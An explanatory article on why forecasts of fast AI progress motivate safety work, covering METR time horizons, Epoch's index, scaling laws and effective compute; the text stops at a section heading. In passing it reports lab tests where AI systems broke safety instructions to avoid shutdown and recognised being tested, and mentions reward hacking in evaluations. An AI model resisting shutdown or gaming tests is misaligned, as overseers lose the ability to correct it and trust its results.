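# Expected gains in AI capability over the next decade and the case they make for AI safety work

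## What is the argument from expected AI progress to safety work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the late 2010s, and many of the people who build, study and regulate it expect it to keep improving into the mid-2030s. Many of them also cite this as a main reason to work on safety today. They argue roughly that much more capable systems will probably arrive within about ten years, and that some of those systems could do catastrophic damage if they failed or were misused. They add that nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably, and that the research should start now because it will take a while.

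AI companies and a United Nations scientific panel make this argument, and a statistician made a version of it in the 1960s. People who reject it usually reject one particular part, so this section lays out the parts separately, after defining a few terms.

### Frontier models and the vocabulary of AI safety

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so the frontier models of 2023 no longer count as frontier models. "General-purpose" means the same model can write essays and code, answer chemistry questions and operate a web browser, whereas a chess program only plays chess.

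These models are neural networks, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. They learn their skills in training instead of having them written in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes this training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after a mistake so that the network does slightly better. A language model's task at this stage is mostly to predict the next piece of text, and the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward it for good outputs, which turns a text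 predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. More recently, developers have made large gains by letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Acquiring the chips, data and staff to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A model's skills and habits come from training rather than a design document, so even its developers often can't predict them, as Bengio and colleagues note.

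Capability is how well an AI system performs tasks, and over how wide a range. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A system can be capable without being aligned. For example, a model might find and repair security holes in software but secretly add a new one. Safety covers more than alignment, because even a model that does exactly what its user wants may be dangerous if the user wants to steal.

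AI safety work is research, testing, company rules and public policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Examples include an experiment on why models mislead their users and a law that requires companies to report accidents.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The useful ones are probability distributions (say, a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040) rather than single dates. A common choice of level is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Bengio and colleagues define as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Other forecasters use a lower level, that of skilled humans on most cognitive work, so their forecasts will come out earlier.

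### The five premises

With those terms in hand, the argument looks like this:

1. AI capability will probably grow a great deal within about ten years.
2. That growth may reach levels at which a failure, or deliberate misuse, would be catastrophic.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe.
4. Finding out takes time.
5. Work done now improves the odds.

Therefore serious safety work is warranted now.

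The claim about growth is an empirical forecast that will be confirmed or refuted over the next decade, and expert reviews are cautious about it. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, is more confident about recent progress than about future progress. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, but extrapolates from that finding only conditionally.

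Premise 2 mixes a forecast with a value judgement. What a very capable system could do in the hands of a criminal, or after a failure of control, is a factual matter, though a hard one. How bad an outcome has to be before it deserves the word "catastrophic", and how much a small chance of it should weigh, are not factual matters at all. The UN panel wrote that the gap between fast-growing capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the press release that the United Nations (2026) put out with the report, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. That is a weaker claim than it sounds. Science offers few guarantees about anything, and the lack of one does not tell anybody how likely the harm is. (Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety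 Report*, so the two documents are not quite two independent witnesses.)

The premise that nobody knows how to make such systems safe concerns the present state of knowledge, so anyone can check it today. It also has the most direct support of the premises. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and the growing ability of leading systems to recognise when they are being tested. Such laboratory results are poor evidence of how often a system would misbehave in ordinary use, but they support the premise because they are good evidence that present training methods do not rule the behaviour out.

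Estimating how long the research will take also requires a forecast, this time about science and institutions. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues describe the same dilemma and add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, a risk that advocates of early action sometimes leave out.

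The remaining claim, that work done now improves the odds, is a judgement about tractability. It is probably the hardest of the five to test, because a safety method that works on today's models may not carry over to far more capable ones, and nobody can run the experiment until those models exist.

Even if all five are true, the conclusion does not follow without one more judgement of value, namely that the benefit is worth the cost. A little arithmetic makes the dependence plain. Let *p* be the chance that AI reaches dangerous levels of capability within the decade, *q* the chance of a catastrophe if it does, *r* the fraction of that risk which work begun now would remove, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the work. Then, for someone who goes by expected value, the work is worth doing when

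*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* and *q* are each 10% and *r* is 1%. Their product is one in ten thousand, so against a disaster that would kill a million people, the work saves a hundred lives on average. A modest forecast can therefore still support the conclusion if the stakes are large enough. But *r* has to measure the gain from starting now compared with starting *later*, rather than with never starting. If the same researchers could do the same work just as well in 2032, *r* and the whole product are close to zero, and the argument for beginning now fails whatever the forecasts are. Some readers will also distrust any argument that multiplies small, guessed numbers by enormous losses, and they will want better evidence for *p* and *q* than this illustration needs.

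### From 1965 to the current wave

The British statistician I. J. Good set out most of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is such an activity, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of a frontier model. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen (the passage is reproduced on organism.earth's page of Good's quotations).

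Five years later, in 1970, Good made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a confident prediction of when an ultraintelligent machine will arrive. He wrote that even if the chance of one arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early writing on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but they had not.

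The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which concerns intellects that greatly outperform humans in virtually all domains of interest. The research field stayed tiny for some years afterward. One reader, commenting on the 2022 forum post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, cited a count of new alignment papers and posts that rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. The count overstates the growth in formal research because posts on a specialist forum grew much faster than papers, but both started from very low numbers.

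The current wave is the growth since 2022, when chatbots reached the general public, and it is most visible in funding. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grantmakers, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expects to go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. The 2026 figures are plans, and some money appears under more than one funder. Safety efforts inside the AI companies are much less impressive. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and likens the investment in them to a rounding error beside what companies spend on making their systems more powerful.

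### A worked example: Anthropic in March 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is one of the fullest statements of the argument from inside the industry. Anthropic is an American company that builds the Claude family of frontier models, and it had only just begun to offer Claude to outside users when it published this. The text is therefore an early view from an interested party, but it is useful because Anthropic explains its reasoning.

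The argument starts from two trends that some of Anthropic's founders noticed in the mid-2010s. Larger AI systems were consistently more capable, and the compute used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of these founders worked out "scaling laws", which let developers predict how much a model will improve as they enlarge it and train it on more data. Researchers at the time could name several possible barriers to progress, including logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling pictures as well as text. By 2023, in Anthropic's judgement, AI had overcome several of them. Training also still cost far less than a big scientific instrument such as the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was room to spend more.

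The step from there to "the coming decade" is in a footnote. The jump between the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) came mostly from using about 250 times more compute. Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times more compute than GPT-3, and expected a further increase of about 1,000 times over the following five years. That is roughly fourfold growth a year, so the company was assuming a marked slowdown from the tenfold annual rate it had reported for the past. The expected increase is 3.0 factors of ten, compared with 2.4 from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

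The argument up to this point extrapolates from public numbers, but Anthropic acknowledged that the next step relies on intuition. The company wrote that a jump of that size "feels to many of us" as if it could bring human-level performance across most tasks, and said that nearly all the disagreement among its staff was about this step. It concluded that the evidence supports a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. The calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms, which would tend to make that happen sooner.

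Ten per cent is a modest figure, and the main text makes a stronger claim: staff tended to think the whole picture of rapid progress "more likely than not". But the case for safety work relies only on the weaker claim that the picture is too plausible to dismiss with confidence. Good made the same argument in 1970 without giving a figure.

Anthropic gave two reasons why rapid progress could be dangerous. First, people may be unable to catch the errors of a system more competent than themselves, much as a novice can't spot a chess grandmaster's bad moves, so they may not notice that it is pursuing the wrong goals. Second, rapid progress would upset economies and the balance of power between nations, and might set off races in which companies or governments deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. The company wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly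 helpful, honest and harmless. It expected safety methods to require repeated trial and error, because researchers could not plan them in advance. It therefore concluded that it was "prudent to do foundational work now", although the systems of 2023 posed no imminent concern.

Anthropic hedged nearly every step of the argument. It said that its picture of rapid progress "may be completely wrongheaded" and that its own work on AI may have biased it. It also acknowledged that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong, "often laughably so". Both dangers might be unreal or easy to fix, and the company sorted the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios according to how hard safety proves to be. These are real concessions, but they do little to weaken the argument, which requires only that its claims be plausible.

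When Anthropic explained why it exists, it wrote that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, and may be difficult or impossible to work on without such systems. If so, much early research will miss its target, and the premise that work done now improves the odds seems weaker. Anthropic's answer was that safety researchers must work on frontier models, which in practice meant a company that builds them. This is an additional premise, and the one that justifies Anthropic's business. Someone can accept the other five premises and still think that another company at the frontier makes the danger arrive sooner. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that safety-minded research would speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called its position a balancing act.

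## How fast are AI systems improving, and how is that measured?

When Anthropic set out its argument in 2023, it could extrapolate how much compute would go into future models but had to guess what they would be able to do. Researchers have since measured capability across dozens of models and several years. Their results are the most direct evidence that AI will grow much more capable.

AI capability is hard to measure over long periods. Researchers usually use benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which a model gets a percentage score. Once models approach 100%, the benchmark can't measure further improvement and researchers have to write a harder one, but 30% on the new test can't be compared directly with 90% on the old one. Developers also track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, but a lower loss doesn't show which jobs the model can now do.

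METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a scale with no upper limit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and rates a model by the length of task it can complete, which METR calls the model's time horizon.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, uses 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest only require looking up a fact, and the longest would take a specialist more than a day. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

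People are then timed doing the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they work with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and relied on an expert's figure instead.

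METR then gives each model six separate tries at each of the same tasks, using software that lets the model run commands and see the results. Reviewers look for "reward hacking", where a model meets the scoring program's criteria without doing the task.

The last step is to fit a curve. A model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, and a logistic curve describes the slide from one to the other. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, the curve is

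log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

A stronger model has a higher α, and β measures how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of one hour and β = 0.7 would have an 80% horizon about two doublings shorter (1.39/0.7), or roughly 15 minutes. A model that completes one-hour tasks half the time may therefore be dependable only on much shorter ones.

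The method works because the time a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR suggested this is because AI agents seem to fail more from losing track over a long series of steps than from lacking the knowledge for any single step.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who has known the code for years. METR also wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complicated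 system in which every repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

### Results from 2019 to 2026

METR found in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It recalculated the trend in January 2026 with more tasks and got about the same figure for the whole period, 196 days. But growth was faster in recent years, with the horizon doubling every 131 days from 2023 onward and every 89 days from 2024 onward. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling about every three and a half months multiplies it by about ten.

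| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
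| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5–55 hours |

The first five rows are METR's figures from January 2026, before it corrected an error in its curve fitting that March. The figures depend on which tasks are in the collection. When METR replaced its old set of 170 tasks with the new one, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. Some of the apparent acceleration came from that change, because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones.

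The intervals in the lower rows are very wide because few tasks were left that the models failed. The curve's 50% point is easy to locate when a model has many successes on one side of it and many failures on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, which left few tasks that could show where its limit was. For this reason, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, although Cotra works at METR and had just conceded that a forecast made that January was too low. The human data are also weakest for the long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its running page of results in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

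METR's remedy was a new collection with much longer tasks. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is still doubling about every 3.6 months. The new collection extends the scale to longer tasks, but the human completion times remain its weakest part because most of them are estimates.

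### Extending the trend

Extrapolating the trend is reasonable over a short period. If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, it would have to grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128), to reach the roughly 2,000 hours a full-time employee works in a year. Models would reach year-long tasks in mid-2030 if each doubling took seven months (49 months in total), or in mid-2028 if each took 3.6 months (about 25 months).

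Uncertainty about the starting point matters less than the choice of growth rate. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. That range corresponds to ten months of progress at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one. The choice between the two rates makes a difference of two years, and that difference grows the further ahead the projection goes.

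Over ten years it gets out of hand:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 10 years | Horizon, starting from 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17 | 2.3 million hours, or about 1,200 work-years |
| 3.6 months | 33 | 170 billion hours, or about 87 million work-years |

Neither number is reliable as a literal forecast. Nobody can time an expert on a task of 1,200 work-years, so the scale stops being meaningful long before tasks reach that length. When people do something that large, they split it among thousands of workers, and METR deliberately excludes work that splits easily. The two answers also differ by a factor of about 75,000, although they start from the same model and use growth rates that METR measured. Even the fairly narrow interval METR gave for its 131-day doubling time, 107 to 161 days, leads to results that differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 over a decade. Both numbers also depend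 on whatever drives the growth continuing undisturbed for ten years.

The measured trend is informative about the next two or three years, but what it implies for the mid-2030s is much vaguer. Unless the growth stops, even the slow historical rate would let models handle software projects longer than a year, years before then.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one organisation's tasks in one line of work, so a second measure built differently is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Because models have taken different tests, Epoch uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. A model earns more credit for doing well on a test that other strong models fail.

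This lets the index cover a wider range of abilities than the time horizon does and stay usable when any single benchmark is retired. But its units mean nothing by themselves. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and GPT-5, at 150, doesn't correspond to a specific amount of anything.

Growth in the index also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: its index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later part, which is a fairer test than fitting the whole record at once. On the first three measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer,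 and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and have improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models on this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that developers have not trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The exception still matters because the three measures that did show acceleration all rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

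### Does the growth follow an S-curve?

Few things grow exponentially forever, and many follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then rises steadily, then flattens. Growth stops speeding up at the inflection point, in the middle of the S. In the usual symmetrical version, this point is at half the curve's final height.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve matched the data closely and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. This result directly challenges METR's earlier claim that an S-curve would place the inflection far in the future.

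Later models have exceeded the ceiling implied by the fit. In the spring and summer of 2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes on the task collection then in use. If that was half the curve's final height, the ceiling was about three and a half hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and eleven days later METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results. The lower end of that model's interval is 5.3 hours, and the lower end for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. The simple S-curve was therefore wrong, or at least its inflection point was nowhere near June 2025.

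The fitting method probably contributed. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so the early models, with horizons of seconds or a few minutes, had almost no effect on the fit. The curve followed the latest models, whose horizons of two or three hours happened to lie roughly on a straight line.

The paper's more elaborate proposal has matched later results better. It models the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in reasoning. The fitted curves have inflection points in November 2024 and on 6 June 2026, respectively. By this formula, the horizon could not grow to much more than double its June 2026 level without some new development. Horizons went from 16 hours or more in the spring to about a working week in METR's November update. That is roughly a doubling, but the two figures come from different sets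 of tasks and both have wide margins of error. Results from 2027 will be a much stronger test.

Ge and colleagues also proved that if several technologies each follow an S-curve, start at different times and multiply one another's effects, their combined progress looks roughly exponential until the last one flattens. On that view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. They often have, but nothing guarantees it. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are.

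METR answers that it has seen no slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to doubt both the date of June 2025 and the idea that the data can rule out a ceiling.

### Are hours a good unit of difficulty?

The vertical axis of METR's graph measures task length in human hours, and equal steps along it may not correspond to equal steps in anything else. This is another possible weakness of the trend line, separate from whether the trend will continue.

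METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the formula's straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in the collection is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

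This changes the picture of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons fell in the flat region, but hardly affects the strongest models. The two statisticians do not dispute the exponential trend. METR does not use release dates to estimate horizons, so the trend was not built into the method. When the statisticians estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points almost coincided. They warn that beyond about 30 hours, where the data stop, the relation between time and difficulty could flatten again or steepen. If it flattens, horizons will rise sharply without much real improvement, and if it steepens, they will appear to stall.

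The relation between how long a task takes people and whether models can do it may not hold for other kinds of work either. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend its method to understanding videos, where human time poorly predicted what models could do. They also cite a 2026 study that found much the same across a wide range of ordinary work tasks.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more general objection. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth anywhere on the scale, but no scale of AI capability has equal units like this, so phrases like "improving exponentially" and "hitting a wall" describe the scale as much as the machine. I think that is correct, and it makes "exponential" a poor summary of AI progress in general. The objection applies less to a claim stated in hours, because a model that completes week-long software jobs can do something that a model limited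 to five-minute jobs can't, whichever scale is used.

The human times could also be wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, tested how much this matters. METR treats each task's human time as exact, ignores the attempts in which people failed, and fills some gaps with guesses. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some experts fail is harder than it appears from the successful attempts alone. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

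The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift any predicted date by four months at the fast rate or eight at the slow one. An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short for a typical expert, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not check this because METR has not published the necessary data.

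### Checkable tasks and judgement

The largest doubt about METR's trend concerns what it measures. Every task in the older collections has a result that a program can score, but much valuable work doesn't. For example, no test can quickly show whether a researcher chose the right question.

The difference matters because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Programming and mathematics suit this method well because code can be tested and answers can be checked. Epoch AI noted that the acceleration it found was concentrated in these fields and may not extend to others.

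METR's November 2026 update tested this directly, with tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none good enough to use. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised by the shortfall and welcomed the move to more creative tests.

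Models are improving at this kind of work too. Faisal reports that on the evaluation-design task, METR rated all the models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But there are only a few such tasks, and human judges' ratings have no natural unit like the hour, so no one can yet plot a trend or predict when models will do this work well enough to be useful.

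Results on ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the jobs its employees give them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original collection.

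In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google. The estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about both present capability and future growth, and that the gap is widening.

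The direction of that finding is believable, because METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that models do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test. The size is much less certain, because Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons and compared those with company data, rather than comparing two measurements of the same thing. Some of the jobs that employees gave the models may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two models at the top of the index, has not published comparable figures.

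Even if Naam's ratios are right, a constant gap would only delay AI's gains on work requiring judgement. A fortyfold gap is a little over five doublings, or about 19 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. The more serious possibility is that AI improves at a slower *rate* on such work. The gap would then widen every year, and METR's trend would be little help in predicting when AI could run a company or direct a research programme. It would still help predict narrower skills such as breaking into computer systems, where success is clear without a panel of judges.

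## What drives the improvement, and can it continue for a decade?

Developers have five main ways to keep METR's trend going. They can use more computation to train a model, give it more or better text, find algorithms that get more out of each operation, put it through more reinforcement learning after pretraining, or let it compute for longer before it answers. Some of these are much closer to a limit than others, so how long the trend can continue depends on how much each has contributed to it.

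### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates the size of a run to the model's pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns in this way to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

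The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the training text is finite. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 (this α and β are unrelated to those in METR's curve). Other researchers have since got somewhat different constants from the same data, so the numbers below are illustrative. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, because each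 weight takes about six operations per token.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. More compute can reduce only the last two terms, which add up to about 0.25. If a developer divides the extra compute well between weights and text, using ten times as much removes about 30% of that 0.25, or 0.07, and the next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, or 0.05. Halving the reducible part takes about 90 times as much compute.

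Returns to compute therefore diminish, but predictably enough to persuade companies to keep spending. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). They can't use it to forecast which abilities will appear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on the company's test data began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for over two decades, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)).

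### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers combine both kinds of progress in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date.

The training compute of frontier models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, according to O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. A six-month doubling is fourfold growth a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Together they give

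4 × 6 = 24 times more effective compute each year.

After three years, compute has grown 64-fold and efficiency 216-fold, so a developer can train a model that would have needed almost 14,000 times the starting compute with the original methods. Even on these figures, efficiency contributes a little more than half of the growth, measured in doublings.

Kaplan gives algorithmic progress a larger share. In December 2026 he wrote that it has dominated recent growth in capability, and that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's outside estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10^25. A model that used 10^26 three years later would have only five times as much compute, whereas one that kept up with fourfold growth a year would have used more than 10^27. If efficiency grew sixfold a year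 over those three years, it would account for over three quarters of the doublings in effective compute.

Anthropic has clarified that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply in the same thread points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. A chip shortage would therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

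The sixfold estimate is less secure than the compute trend. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured efficiency directly. They took a public model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using different combinations of design and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these make a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far below the sixfold estimate.

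Some of the difference comes from what each study counts. Patel and Han looked only at pretraining with public methods, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26. Many innovations are worthwhile only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which splitting a model into specialised parts multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by 4 in a run of 10^25. Patel and Han similarly suggest that model designs may have contributed mainly by making very large runs possible, since training at that scale tends to become unstable or run out of memory.

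Davidson's example shows why compute and efficiency aren't independent, although multiplying them assumes they are. Some of the measured gain in efficiency comes from having scaled up and would shrink if scaling stopped.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

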